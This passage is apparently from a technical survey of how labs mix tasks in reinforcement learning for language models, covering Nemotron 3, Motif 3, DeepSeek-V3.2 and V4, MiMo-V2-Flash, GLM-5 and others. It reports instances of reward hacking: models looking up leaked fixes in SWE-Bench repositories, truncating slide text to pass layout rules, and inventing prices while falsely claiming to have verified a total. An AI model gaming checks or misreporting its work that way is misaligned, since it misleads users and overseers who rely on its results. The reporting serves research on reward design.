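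In two experiments, training on one kind of task changed the model's behavior on others. In the first, reinforcement learning on image tasks raised scores on text-only tests. The score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 84.7 to 86.4. In the second, the Kimi Team trained Kimi K2 Thinking, an earlier reasoning model, alternating between ordinary training and phases with a length limit. In those phases, answers to problems the model already solved often enough were rewarded only if they stayed within the limit. This shortened responses by 25% to 30% on average. Training this way on math and programming alone also shortened responses on MMLU-Pro and on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science. The team reports only slight losses in accuracy.

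The result on length is direct evidence that a habit rewarded in math and code can spread to other subjects. But GPQA and MMLU-Pro consist of exam questions, so the experiment does not show whether the model also now gives shorter answers to people asking for advice.

### Kimi K3 and the later Qwen models

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters, in July 2026. The company's launch post, Kimi (2026), refers readers to a technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), for the details of training. Diogenes's public study notes on that report, also titled *Kimi K3*, give the order of training as SFT, then reinforcement learning of nine specialists, then distillation into one model. The specialists cover general, agentic and coding work, each at three levels of reasoning effort. The final model has no single task mix, because its training depends on how much each specialist contributed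 as well as on the tasks each was trained on.

*Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*, a newsletter article, adds that Moonshot AI created 51.2 million sandboxes across training and evaluation. This figure shows the scale of agent work but not the number of tasks, because evaluation used some of the sandboxes and one training rollout may need several.

Qwen disclosed less after Qwen3. Its July 2025 update split the reasoning and direct-answer modes into separate models. Qwen reports better tool use and closer agreement with users' preferences on "subjective and open-ended tasks", but the announcement does not connect these improvements to any change in the training mix. Stanford CRFM's *Alibaba Transparency Report*, part of an index that scores developers on openness, gave Alibaba 0 for disclosing how it acquires its data.

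Qwen3.5 followed in 2026. In November of that year, the bibliography of *What Broke & Why* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning for language models, still listed the Qwen3.5 technical report as forthcoming. By then, outside researchers were already training newer Qwen models. *Environment Duels* (2026), for example, trained four copies of Qwen3.8-27B for one epoch each, every copy on 200 environments from a different author model. Those counts cover only the training the researchers added, not Alibaba's own training of the model.

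### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google

The developers of the leading closed models have published even less about their mixes. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) says that its reasoning models learn to reason through reinforcement learning, and describes the training data only by broad source, such as public web pages, material from partners, and text from users and human trainers. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) lists similar sources and names human and AI feedback as training methods. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) is slightly more specific about tasks, mentioning multi-step reasoning, problem solving and theorem proving. None of the three gives prompt counts, sampling ratios or step counts by domain. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish long documents on the values they want their models to have, but these do not give the share of reinforcement learning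 devoted to teaching those values.

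## Many environments in one run: Nemotron 3 and similar recipes

NVIDIA publishes much more about its Nemotron models than OpenAI, Anthropic or Google do about theirs. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists the number of tasks in each part of the main reinforcement learning stage for a 31.6-billion-parameter model. Each training batch mixes math, programming, exam questions and office work. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) extends the approach to a model almost four times as large.

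### How one run can train on everything

Each batch contains prompts from every domain, and the software sends each rollout to the program that scores that kind of task. GRPO compares a rollout only with other rollouts for the same prompt, so it never compares a math score with a score for office work. The domains can therefore use different scoring rules and still contribute to the same update.

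NVIDIA calls each combination of tasks and scoring rule an environment, so a recipe with 21 environments may include multiple-choice questions as well as simulated workplaces.

NVIDIA trained its earlier models on one domain after another. In a white paper on the Nemotron 3 family, NVIDIA (2025) says that training on many domains at once is more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall, and that training in stages often weakened some capabilities. One plausible reason is that during a stage that contains only code, nothing rewards the model for keeping its math skills. In a mixed run, an update that makes the model worse at math lowers its math rewards in later batches, so training can repair the damage.

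The white paper includes software engineering, search and chat among the tasks trained simultaneously. But Nano's mixed stage has none of the three, and Super has a separate stage for software engineering, so neither model was trained on all the tasks at once.

### The task list for Nemotron 3 Nano

NVIDIA rounds most of its counts to the nearest thousand. Adding them up gives about 350,000 tasks.

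| Domain | Tasks | Share | What earns the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions, mainly science | 135,000 | 38.6% | The correct option |
| Competition math | 121,000 | 34.6% | The correct answer |
| Instruction following | 49,000 | 14.0% | Meeting the constraints |
| Competition programming | 22,000 | 6.3% | Passing the tests |
| Long documents | 12,000 | 3.4% | A judge model's approval |
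| Structured output | 9,000 | 2.6% | Matching the required format |
| Agentic tool use | about 1,690 | 0.5% | The correct final state of a database |
| Total | about 349,700 | 100% | |

The math problems come from two public datasets, DAPO (17,000) and Skywork (104,000). Rules check 46,000 of the instruction-following tasks, and a judge model scores the other 3,000, which involve subtler instructions spread over several turns of conversation. Each long-document question requires information from at least five documents.

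Agent tasks make up about one prompt in 207. In 690 of them, the model sends emails and schedules meetings in a simulated office with five databases and 26 tools. In roughly 1,000 others, it helps bank customers with problems such as a blocked credit card, and has to ask for missing information. The verifier runs the model's tool calls and compares the resulting database with the correct one.

In the structured-output tasks, the model has to summarize a document in JSON, a text format that programs can read, using a specified set of fields. The reward depends only on the format, so an inaccurate summary with the right fields earns the full reward. NVIDIA left out a reward for content to keep the scoring simple.

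The list contains no open-ended chat or safety prompts, which enter Nano's training in a separate stage.

### Why the list does not give the shares of training

NVIDIA first has the SFT model attempt the tasks and removes those it always solves. It then keeps the ratio between domains the same in every batch, regardless of how many tasks each domain has. It does not state the ratio, so readers cannot use the task counts to work out each domain's share of the sampled tasks.

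The sampling ratio could make a large difference for agent tasks. Nano trains on 128 prompts per step. The table below compares sampling in proportion to the list with a hypothetical equal split, which would give each of the seven domains about 18 prompts per step. The comparison does not account for the tasks that the filter removed.

| Domain | Prompts per batch if sampling follows the list | Passes over the list in 1,000 steps with equal shares |
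|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 49.4 | 0.14 |
| Math | 44.3 | 0.15 |
| Instruction following | 17.9 | 0.37 |
| Programming | 8.1 | 0.83 |
| Long documents | 4.4 | 1.5 |
| Structured output | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| Agentic tool use | 0.6 | 10.8 |

If tasks were sampled in proportion to their listed counts, many batches would contain no agent tasks. With equal shares, agent tasks would make up 14% of the draws, and the model would train on each of the 1,690 agent tasks almost 11 times but on only about a seventh of the math problems. The actual ratio could lie between these cases or outside them.

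NVIDIA has also released a training blend, a file of prompts that others can use to run a similar recipe. *Stage 2*, its guide to using the file, lists six environments, omitting those with long documents and bank customers, and gives no ratio either. The guide's settings make one pass through the file, so counting the rows for each environment would give its share of the prompts drawn in a completed public run. These counts would not reveal the mix used to train the released model, because NVIDIA says the public data are only a subset of what it used.

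The guide averages the loss per token, so response length may affect how much a domain counts in training. It also excludes responses that reach the limit of about 49,000 tokens before finishing, which reduces the weight of domains where this happens often. The guide sets the KL penalty to zero.

### From easy to hard within each domain

While the ratio between domains stays fixed, the difficulty of the prompts changes. NVIDIA uses the SFT model's pass rate on each task as a measure of difficulty and chooses a target distribution of pass rates for every batch. The target is a Gaussian, or bell curve, whose center moves steadily from easy tasks to hard ones. Written as a formula, the fraction of a domain's prompts with pass rate p at step t is proportional to

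exp(−(p − μ_t)² ÷ 2σ²)

where μ_t is the center of the curve at that step and σ is its width. NVIDIA lowers μ_t in a straight line over the run. Suppose it goes from 0.8 to 0.2, with σ at 0.2. At the start, a batch would contain about 90 times as many tasks with a pass rate of 80% as tasks with a pass rate of 20%. Halfway through there would be equal numbers of both, and by the end the first ratio would be reversed.

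Kimi k1.5's sampling rule also favors problems the model gets wrong, but it can move training from one domain to another as the model improves, whereas NVIDIA's schedule changes the difficulty without changing the number of prompts from each domain.

The schedule should also help each domain keep its weight in the updates, because harder tasks avoid some of the groups with equal rewards that easy tasks produce as the model improves. When progress levels off, NVIDIA remeasures the pass rates with the best model so far and builds a new schedule.

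The company compared the schedule with random sampling, using the same ratio between domains and starting from an intermediate SFT model. With the schedule, learning was stable across several domains. Random sampling biased the model toward easier tasks and kept it from learning the harder ones well. The comparison supports changing the difficulty over time, but it doesn't show which ratio between domains works best.

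### Chat between two mixed stages

Nano goes through the mixed stage twice, with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in between. In RLHF, a reward model scores the responses, and the batch size is the same as in the mixed stage, at 128 prompts with 16 rollouts each. DeepSeek-R1 had its chat training in the last 400 steps, whereas Nano returns to math, code and tools after RLHF. Comparing chat scores from before and after the second mixed stage would help show whether training on verifiable tasks erodes newly trained chat behavior.

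NVIDIA's guide also includes a short DPO stage to reduce hallucinated tool use. It lowered the hallucination rate from 8.3% to 0.7% and raised the score on the AIME 2025 math exam from 80.9% to 84.6%. The math score may have risen because the model wasted fewer attempts on tools it didn't have. A list of reinforcement learning tasks would omit this stage, even though it affected the math score.

### Nemotron 3 Super: 21 environments and six data blends

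Super has 120.6 billion parameters, and its mixed stage uses 37 datasets in 21 environments. NVIDIA kept Nano's competition math problems and added versions in which the model can run Python, along with an environment for checking formal proofs. It also added harder science questions, software fixes that the model writes in a single step, tasks in a computer terminal, and the Reasoning Gym collection of reasoning tasks. Two environments concern safety, one for unnecessary refusals and one for jailbreaks. A preference model scores chat responses throughout the mixed stage. NVIDIA's guide to this part of the training, *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)*, describes the domains but gives no task count or sampling ratio for each.

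The training has three main stages. NVIDIA's *Stage 2*, the general guide for Super, divides them into six parts. Each part has its own data blend and starts from the model the previous part produced.

| Setting | Mixed, three parts | Software, part 1 | Software, part 2 | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per step | 256 | 64 | 16 | 128 |
| Rollouts per prompt | 16 | 16 | 32 | 16 |
| Rollouts per step | 4,096 | 1,024 | 512 | 2,048 |
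| Maximum sequence length in tokens | 49,000, later 65,000 | 131,000 | 196,000 | 49,000 |
| Learning rate | 0.000003 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 |
| KL penalty | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.0001 |

The mixed stage uses three blends in succession, so an exact ratio for one of them would not describe the whole stage. The settings also omit the number of steps, which readers would need to compare the amount of software training with the rest. Software engineering could supply few of the prompts in each step and still account for a large part of the generated text, because its sequences can be three times as long. NVIDIA has released a subset of Super's data as separate blends, and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* lists seven such files for the largest model in the family, one for each stage.

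### Why software engineering has its own stage

NVIDIA kept software engineering out of the mixed stage because its long rollouts would hold up the faster tasks. In the second part of the software training, the model works in a real code repository inside an isolated container until it produces a fix, and it earns a reward if the fix passes the repository's tests. These rollouts take much longer than a math solution and need a longer context.

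Super's training reduces such waiting by generating rollouts and updating the model on separate GPUs. The model can therefore receive new weights in the middle of a rollout, so one rollout may contain text from more than one version of the model. NVIDIA keeps the version generating rollouts at most one step behind the version being trained. Nano's training was synchronous, so each update had to wait for the whole batch to finish.

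The second software part has few prompts per step but twice as many rollouts for each, which suits tasks that the model rarely solves.

Many of Super's agent prompts are single turns from a longer task. To save computing power, NVIDIA used PivotRL, which takes an expert model's recorded solutions and picks out the turns where the model in training is uncertain what to do next. The model practices only those turns and earns a reward if its action is close enough to the expert's. One recorded task can supply several turns, so the number of agent prompts may overstate the number of tasks.

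### A small share with a wide effect

NVIDIA does publish one share for Super, that of the mixed-stage prompts that train its low-effort mode, in which the model reasons briefly. Answers to these prompts are rewarded for being both correct and short. The prompts at first made up 2% of the total and covered math, science and competition programming. NVIDIA later reduced them to 1% and dropped programming. In a batch of 256, that means two or three prompts instead of about five.

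According to NVIDIA, the low-effort mode improved across a wide set of benchmarks during this stage, although the prompts came from only two or three domains. Moonshot AI similarly found that rewarding brevity in math and programming shortened Kimi's responses to other exam questions. A domain that supplies a small share of the prompts may therefore still have a large effect on the model. However, Super had already been trained on low-effort reasoning in SFT, so its result shows only that a few prompts can strengthen a behavior the model has already learned.

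### What happened with one environment alone

In both model reports, NVIDIA justifies the mixed stage by reporting that performance fell without it. Training Nano on a single environment often caused "un-recoverable degradation" on other benchmarks, and the Super report describes "severe regressions". Training on all environments together produced stable gains. Neither report gives the scores behind this finding, the environments NVIDIA tried, the length of the runs, or the benchmarks that declined.

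A run with only one environment fills every batch with prompts from it, so after 1,000 steps the model has practiced that domain far more than it would have in a mixed run of the same length. The damage could therefore come from the lack of variety or from too much training on one task. Comparing the runs after the same number of prompts from the shared domain would help separate these explanations.

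Ai2 saw a similar pattern in Olmo 3, whose AlpacaEval score tended to fall when the team trained on instruction following alone. DeepSeek-R1's first reinforcement learning stage was more varied than a single environment and had little overall effect on the chat tests.

In explaining PivotRL, NVIDIA says that SFT on long agent tasks often weakens performance outside the target domain, and that reinforcement learning on complete tasks largely avoids this. That seems to conflict with the claim above, but both could be true if agent tasks do less damage than other single environments, or if NVIDIA means only that reinforcement learning does less damage than SFT. Super's two software parts also train on one kind of work, after the mixed stage. NVIDIA gave them a third of the mixed stage's learning rate, which should limit any damage. Benchmark scores from just before and after these parts would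 show whether the lower rate was enough.

If the regressions are as severe as NVIDIA describes, untrained behavior is less certain to survive. Scores fell on benchmarks for skills that the single environment did not reward. A mixed run protects such skills by rewarding them too, but behavior that none of its environments cover gets no such protection. NVIDIA's benchmarks measure many of the same skills that Super's mixed stage rewards, so steady gains on them are little evidence about behavior outside the mix.

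Although training included chat, the finished model's scores suggest it was not a priority. Super scored 60.5 on SWE-Bench, a test of software fixes, compared with 41.9 for GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model of similar size. On version 2 of ArenaHard, a chat test, Super scored 73.9 and the OpenAI model scored 90.3. The models differ in pretraining and much else, so the task mix may account for only part of these gaps.

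### Motif 3: the case for separate runs

Motif Technologies, a South Korean company, considered a single mixed run and decided against it. Its *Motif 3* (2026) describes 13 domains of scored tasks, which the company divided among six reinforcement learning runs that started from the same SFT model. The runs produced one specialist each for agentic tool use, professional work, long documents, math, code and science, and chat. A seventh specialist, for software engineering, was trained only with SFT. The company then combined the specialists by on-policy distillation.

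| | Nemotron 3 Nano | Nemotron 3 Super | Motif 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 31.6 billion | 120.6 billion | 314 billion |
| Kinds of scored task | 9 environments in the mixed stage | 21 environments in the mixed stage | 13 domains |
| Order of training | Mixed, chat, mixed again | Mixed, software, human feedback | Six separate runs |
| Rollouts per step | 2,048 | 512 to 4,096 | 256 to 1,152 in most runs |
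| Prompts removed beforehand | Always solved | Always solved | Never solved or solved too often |

Motif Technologies gives no prompt counts for these runs. To filter prompts, it has the SFT model attempt each one four to eight times, and those that pass stay in the pool for the whole run. Because it also stopped replacing groups whose responses all receive the same reward, the number of prompts sampled should equal the number of steps times the prompts per step.

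The company uses separate runs partly because some tasks take much longer than others. An attempt at a terminal task can take an hour and 100 turns, and an attempt at a workplace document can take 45 minutes. NVIDIA likewise moved software engineering out of Super's mixed stage.

Motif Technologies also cites differences in how much the rewards vary. A terminal task earns 0 or 1. A question about long documents has four possible rewards, including a third of a point for declining to answer, and some Korean chat responses can earn 1.5 points. This reason is less convincing than the difference in speed, because the company adjusts rewards within each group, which should remove much of the difference in scale.

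The last reason is that when unrelated rewards are mixed, a problem with one can disrupt training on the others. For example, if the model learns to exploit a flaw in the chat judge, developers may have to stop or restart the run for math and code as well. NVIDIA takes nearly the opposite view, that mixed training makes reward hacking less likely. Neither company reports comparing one mixed run with several separate runs on the same tasks and with the same amount of computation.

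The regressions that NVIDIA reports would also matter less in Motif's approach. The math specialist can get worse at conversation without passing this on directly, because the final model learns from it only on math prompts. The final model's behavior could still change outside the seven specialists' domains, since distillation updates its weights.

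## Agent tasks and the environments they run in

Agent tasks were rare in the earlier recipes. DeepSeek-R1's prompt list had none, and agent tasks made up half a percent of Nemotron 3 Nano's. By the end of 2025, DeepSeek-AI had assembled more than 85,000 for a single model. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) explains how the company built and scored these tasks.

### DeepSeek-V3.2's list of agent tasks

| Type of task | Tasks | Share | Environment | Prompts |
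|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 50,275 | 59.0% | Real | Synthetic |
| Code | 24,667 | 28.9% | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| Code interpreter | 5,908 | 6.9% | Real | Extracted from the internet |
| General | 4,417 | 5.2% | Synthetic | Synthetic |
| Total | 85,267 | 100% | | |

In a real environment, the model uses tools that also exist outside training, such as a web search service or a Jupyter notebook (a program for running code piece by piece). About 95% of the tasks run in real environments, but 64% of the prompts are synthetic. DeepSeek-AI says the prompts do not come from user interactions.

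The 1,827 synthesized environments contain only the 4,417 general tasks, or about 2.4 tasks each. The other 80,850 tasks use real tools. The company's summary counts both groups in its total of over 85,000 prompts, so dividing that total by the summary's figure of over 1,800 environments would give a misleading average of about 47 prompts per environment.

The table covers only agent tasks, and search makes up 59% of them. DeepSeek-AI trained the model on reasoning, agent and alignment tasks in one mixed stage lasting thousands of steps. It doesn't report prompt counts for the reasoning and alignment tasks or the ratio between the three groups, so search's share of the whole stage is unknown. If agent tasks made up 20% of the prompts sampled in training, and each type of agent task was sampled in proportion to its count in the table, search would make up 12% of all sampled prompts. If agent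 tasks made up 60%, search would make up 35%.

### From a GitHub issue to a test

On GitHub, a user describes a bug in an issue, and a programmer proposes a fix in a pull request. DeepSeek-AI collected millions of pairs of issues and pull requests. It then used simple rules and a language model to keep those with a reasonable description of the problem, a known fix and tests that check the fix.

An agent running on DeepSeek-V3.2 then installed the software that each project needed and ran its tests. DeepSeek-AI accepted an environment only if the known fix made at least one failing test pass and broke no test that had passed before. This produced tens of thousands of environments in languages including Python, Java and C++.

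In training, the model writes its own fix and is rewarded based on the test results. A fix that passes the tests can earn the full reward even if it differs from the programmer's or would be hard for other programmers to maintain.

A repository can also leak the answer. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026), from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, reports that the official environments for SWE-Bench, the test of software fixes, still contained later versions of the code, including the correct fix, so a model could earn rewards by looking them up. Xiaomi measured this behavior in a training experiment with Qwen3-32B by counting commands that search a project's history. It then removed the later versions from its own training environments and reports that its model, MiMo-V2-Flash, shows no such reward hacking.

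The code interpreter tasks are closer to ordinary reasoning problems. They cover math, logic and data science, and the model has to run code to reach the answer.

### Search questions that other agents got wrong

DeepSeek-AI uses several agents to build search questions from obscure subjects found in web text. One agent researches a subject with search tools and writes a question with a reference answer. Several other agents, using different versions of the model and different instructions, try to answer the question. Finally, a verification agent checks all the answers in several passes by searching the web.

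DeepSeek-AI keeps a question only if the reference answer is correct and every other answer is verifiably wrong. This removes easy questions and some ambiguous ones, because a second valid answer also rules a question out. It could also leave many questions that the model being trained never answers correctly, which produce no learning signal. DeepSeek-AI does not report the model's success rate on the questions it keeps.

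Some other search prompts come from the company's existing data for training helpfulness. A judge model scores the responses against detailed rubrics, so part of the search training rewards useful answers as well as correct ones. The table does not show how many of these prompts there are.

### Planning a trip in a synthesized environment

For the general tasks, an agent writes all four parts of the task, namely the environment, the tools, the request and the verifier:

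1. It receives a category, such as travel planning, gathers data from the internet and stores the data in a database.
2. It writes tools for that database, each one a function in code.
3. It writes a simple task and two programs, one that solves the task using only the tools and one that checks a solution. If the checker rejects the solution, the agent revises the programs.
4. It makes the task harder in steps, updating both programs and adding tools where necessary.

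In the published example, a traveler wants a three-day itinerary that starts from Hangzhou and repeats no city, hotel, attraction or restaurant. If the hotel on the second day costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurant meals must cost less than 350 yuan in total, both restaurants need a rating of at least 4.0, and the attraction ticket must cost less than 120 yuan. Cheaper hotels come with looser conditions. The model can call 15 functions, including one that lists a city's hotels and one that submits the finished plan.

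Finding a valid travel plan means searching through many combinations, but a short program can check whether a given plan is valid. The program can only enforce conditions that someone wrote down, so it can pass a plan that the traveler would find exhausting.

DeepSeek-AI ran reinforcement learning on thousands of these tasks and kept those with at least one success in 100 attempts. This filter is generous because a task that the model solves 1% of the time has a 63% chance of passing, even though a group of 16 rollouts on it would usually contain no successes.

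The company also tested models on a random sample of 50 general tasks. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, the preceding model, solved 12% of them on the first attempt, and GPT-5 solved 62%. With four attempts per task, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp solved 26%. It would have solved about 40% if every task had been equally hard for it, so its successes came disproportionately from a few easier tasks.

### Whether training on code carries over

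Xiaomi's list for MiMo-V2-Flash, a model with 309 billion parameters, is almost four times as long as DeepSeek-AI's. Xiaomi rounds its counts to the nearest ten thousand.

| Type of task | Tasks | Share | Environment | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 150,000 | 47% | Real | Synthetic |
| Code | 90,000 | 28% | Real | Real |
| Code | 30,000 | 9% | Real | Synthetic |
| General | 50,000 | 16% | Synthetic | Synthetic |
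| Total | 320,000 | 100% | | |

The 90,000 code tasks with real prompts appear to be the ones from GitHub issues. The 30,000 synthetic ones are probably terminal tasks, since Xiaomi says it made about 30,000 of those from questions on the help forums Stack Overflow and Stack Exchange. Xiaomi also trained the model to build web pages, but the table has no row for this. As with DeepSeek-V3.2, the table leaves out math, conversation and safety. Xiaomi used separate specialist models for different domains, so the table doesn't describe a single mixed run either.

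Xiaomi trained its code agent on about 120,000 environments and reports that this improved performance on other agent tasks and on math, code and general reasoning tests. It concludes that agent training develops "broadly transferable problem-solving capabilities". *Tmax* (2026) reports a similar result for smaller models. Its 13,565 terminal environments reward only the final outcome, and training on them also raised scores on SWE-Bench Verified and the AIME math exam.

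DeepSeek-AI found less transfer. It trained the SFT version of DeepSeek-V3.2 only on the synthesized general tasks, which substantially improved its scores on three tool-use tests. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, whose agent training had covered only search and code, did no better on those tests than the SFT version. But DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp is a separate model with its own earlier training, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the tasks.

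Both findings could be right. Fixing software requires planning, reading error messages and recovering from mistakes, skills that would help with many other problems. It gives less practice in following a company's rules or getting information from a customer. None of these tests shows whether agent training changes how a model gives advice.

### Other reports from 2026

*GLM-5* (2026) describes a model from Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, that went through separate reinforcement learning stages for reasoning, agent tasks and general conversation. In the reasoning stage, math, science, code and reasoning with tools had roughly equal shares. DeepSeek-AI does not disclose the equivalent ratio for its own training. For the agent stage, Z.ai reports thousands of terminal tasks and more than 10,000 software engineering environments in nine programming languages. Software controls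 how many rollouts each type of task contributes and can change the ratio during training, but Z.ai does not publish these numbers.

Z.ai also builds search questions from facts linked across more than two million web pages. It drops a question if a model without tools answers it correctly in any of eight attempts, so the remaining questions are hard to answer from memory. It then removes questions that an early search agent could solve in a few steps.

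Huawei Cloud built a broader set of synthetic workplaces and services for *AgentOmnia* (2026). The set has 52,361 tasks and 5,018 environments, with about 51 tools per environment. The reinforcement learning run used only about 5,000 training examples, so most of the tasks were material for SFT or were not used in the run.

The environments in these reports differ mainly in what the model can change and what the reward depends on.

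| Environment | What the model works with | What the reward depends on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code repository | Files and commands | The project's tests | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Terminal | A computer controlled by text commands | Tests of the final result | *GLM-5* |
| Web search | Search engines and web pages | A reference answer or a rubric | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
| Code interpreter | A notebook that runs code | The answer | *DeepSeek-V3.2* |
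| Synthetic application | A database and custom tools | A checking program or a rubric | *AgentOmnia* |
| Web page design | Code for a working page | A model that watches a video of the page | *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* |
| Slide design | Code for presentation slides | Rules for code, layout and appearance | *GLM-5* |

When Z.ai scored slides by their appearance, the model learned to satisfy the layout rules by cutting off text that was too long or manipulating the spacing. Z.ai changed the software that displays the slides to close these loopholes.

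Environments can also fail for reasons unrelated to the model. If a coding environment crashes, Z.ai excludes the rollout so that the model does not get a low reward for it. If more than half of the rollouts in the group are still valid, Z.ai repeats some of them to fill the gap. Otherwise it drops the whole group.

Even a detailed report can include little about the tasks a model was trained on. *Data Recipes for Agentic Models* (Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the paper on DeepSeek-V4, the successor to DeepSeek-V3.2, has more than 50 pages but only two paragraphs on training data.

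### How the choice of task source changes the result

In the OpenThoughts-Agent project, Raoof and colleagues compared 95 sources of agent tasks by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on 10,000 recorded attempts from each source. The resulting models scored from 0% to 32% on 100 software fixes sampled from SWE-Bench Verified, and from 0.4% to 10.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal.

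No source was best on every benchmark. Training on SWE-Smith, a set of synthetic bug fixes, gave the highest score on software fixes, and training on questions from a help forum for computer users gave the highest score on Terminal-Bench. When the researchers repeated the test with the sources they planned to combine, training on SWE-Smith alone gave 30.7% on software fixes and 4.5% on Terminal-Bench. Training on the same number of examples, drawn equally from the four best sources, gave 29.3% and 8.2%.

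Adding more sources did not keep helping. With 100,000 examples and a 32-billion-parameter model, going from four sources to eight made little difference. Going from eight to 16 lowered the score on software fixes from 49.0% to 40.3%.

All these experiments used SFT, so the best mix for reinforcement learning could be different. Raoof and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on each of eight sources separately, with the same settings and the same 8-billion-parameter starting model. The starting model averaged 15.1 on three agent tests.

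| Source | Average after reinforcement learning | Change |
|---|---|---|
| pymethods2test | 21.7 | +6.6 |
| R2E-Gym | 17.4 | +2.3 |
| Nemotron code | 16.2 | +1.1 |
| InferredBugs | 15.6 | +0.5 |
| Freelance tasks | 15.3 | +0.2 |
| SWE-Smith | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| Code contests | 15.1 | 0.0 |
| NL2Bash | 14.1 | −1.0 |

Repeated runs on the same data differed by about 2 points, so only the first source clearly improved the model. Its tasks are also the least like agent work, since each involves writing a single Python function, with no repository to explore. The researchers found that this training replaced the model's long loops of thinking and searching with a shorter routine of exploring, fixing and submitting.

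SWE-Smith had been the best source for SFT but added nothing here, possibly because the starting model had already trained on SWE-Smith tasks and had less left to learn from them. If so, a source's usefulness depends on what the model has already trained on, which a prompt count doesn't show.

### Customers and colleagues in the score

Almost every agent task helps someone, even if it is only the person who reported a bug. Far fewer tasks require the model to consider anyone besides the person giving the instructions, such as a customer whose account it changes or a colleague whose meeting it moves.

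None of the reports gives a count of these tasks, but the tables allow a rough upper limit. If the tasks occur only among the general tasks, they make up at most 5.2% of DeepSeek-V3.2's agent tasks and 16% of MiMo-V2-Flash's. The true shares are probably lower. In DeepSeek-AI's trip example, only the traveler has anything at stake. Nemotron 3 Nano's simulated office and bank involve other people more directly, but account for very few of its prompts.

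*AgentOmnia* comes closest to covering such situations. Its tasks cover consumer services, business operations and everyday office work. Some involve irreversible actions, where the model should ask for confirmation or refuse. Huawei Cloud also produced training examples using simulated users who leave out information or give misleading details. The company does not say how many of the 5,000 reinforcement learning examples came from each setting.

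Another person's interests affect the reward only if part of the scoring depends on them. The most direct way to include them is an explicit rule, such as a spending limit or a company policy. NVIDIA compares the whole database with its correct final state, which can also protect people nobody mentioned, because an agent that changes the wrong customer's record fails. In a code repository, rerunning tests that passed before can catch a fix for one user that breaks a feature for others.

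A rubric can cover subtler matters, such as whether the model explained a refusal. But Huawei Cloud converts both rule-based and rubric-based scores into 0 or 1, so the reward can't reflect how much an omission matters to the customer. Suppose an agent correctly cancels an order but doesn't tell the customer about a fee. The agent gets the full reward if the rubric leaves out the fee, but if the rubric includes it, the agent may get nothing, the same as an agent that canceled the wrong order.

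Huawei Cloud found an example of this problem when it examined suspicious rollouts with high rewards. In a purchase-planning task, the model invented prices for groceries that were not listed and falsely claimed to have verified the total. The plan only looked complete, but it still received a high reward. The company uses such findings to revise its rewards.

### Why one agent prompt can cost more than a math problem

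DeepSeek-V3.2 uses about 16,000 tokens on average to answer an AIME math problem. An agent task can use far more, because the model writes at every turn and also has to read the text its tools return. One of DeepSeek-AI's sample instructions allows up to 20 code executions for a single programming problem. In testing, the model exceeded its 128,000-token limit on more than 20% of the problems in BrowseComp, a difficult web search test.

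In a hypothetical agent task with 30 turns, the model writes 1,500 tokens and receives 2,500 from a tool in each turn.

| | Math problem | Agent task |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens the model writes | 16,000 | 45,000 |
| Tokens the tools return | 0 | 75,000 |
| Total per rollout | 16,000 | 120,000 |
| Total for 16 rollouts | 256,000 | 1,920,000 |

The agent prompt uses 7.5 times as many tokens in total, but only 2.8 times as many count toward the loss, which excludes tool output.

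Keeping earlier reasoning also fills the context. DeepSeek-R1 discarded earlier reasoning when a new message arrived, which would force an agent to think through the problem again after every tool call. DeepSeek-V3.2 instead keeps the reasoning until the user writes again, which leaves less room for further tool results.

Some developers set different length limits for different tasks, as NVIDIA did for Nemotron 3 Super's software training. Z.ai extended GLM-5's limit to 202,752 tokens during SFT, before reinforcement learning began. Xiaomi sets a separate length limit and sampling quota for each data source but does not publish them. It can also spread a very long rollout over several training steps.

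DeepSeek-V3.2's published formula, like DeepSeek-R1's, averages the loss over the tokens in each response, so the extra tokens in an agent rollout do not give it more weight in training.

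## Separate specialists merged into one model

DeepSeek-AI trained DeepSeek-V3.2 on reasoning, agent and alignment tasks in one mixed stage. For its next model, DeepSeek-V4, it replaced that stage by training a separate specialist for each domain and having a single student model learn from all of them. NVIDIA, Xiaomi, Moonshot AI and Motif Technologies also merged specialists this way. No single list of prompts describes what such a model was trained on, as with Kimi K3.

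### DeepSeek-V4's specialists

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) covers two models, with 284 billion and 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek-AI trained each specialist with SFT on data from its own domain, such as math, coding, agent tasks or instruction following, and then with GRPO, using prompts and rewards for that domain. A judge model used rubrics to score tasks that rules can't check. DeepSeek-AI also trained separate specialists for different levels of reasoning effort, with different length penalties.

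More than ten of these specialists then served as teachers in on-policy distillation, each scoring the student's text in its own domain. Training minimizes

loss = Σ_i w_i × KL(student ‖ teacher_i)

where w_i is the weight of teacher i. The KL divergence measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. At each position in the text it equals

Σ_v p(v) × ln(p(v) ÷ q(v))

where p(v) is the student's probability for token v and q(v) is the teacher's.

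DeepSeek-AI says a teacher's weight typically depends on its "relative importance". It does not publish the weights or the prompt counts, so readers cannot tell whether math made up a tenth of the merge or half of it.

The company says this method largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed reinforcement learning or with averaging the specialists' weights. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) gives a similar reason for merging five specialists into one model. It describes a "see-saw effect" in older ways of combining domains, where improving one domain makes another worse.

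### Scoring every token

Suppose that at one point in an answer the student gives two possible next words a probability of 50% each, while the teacher gives them 80% and 20%. The divergence is

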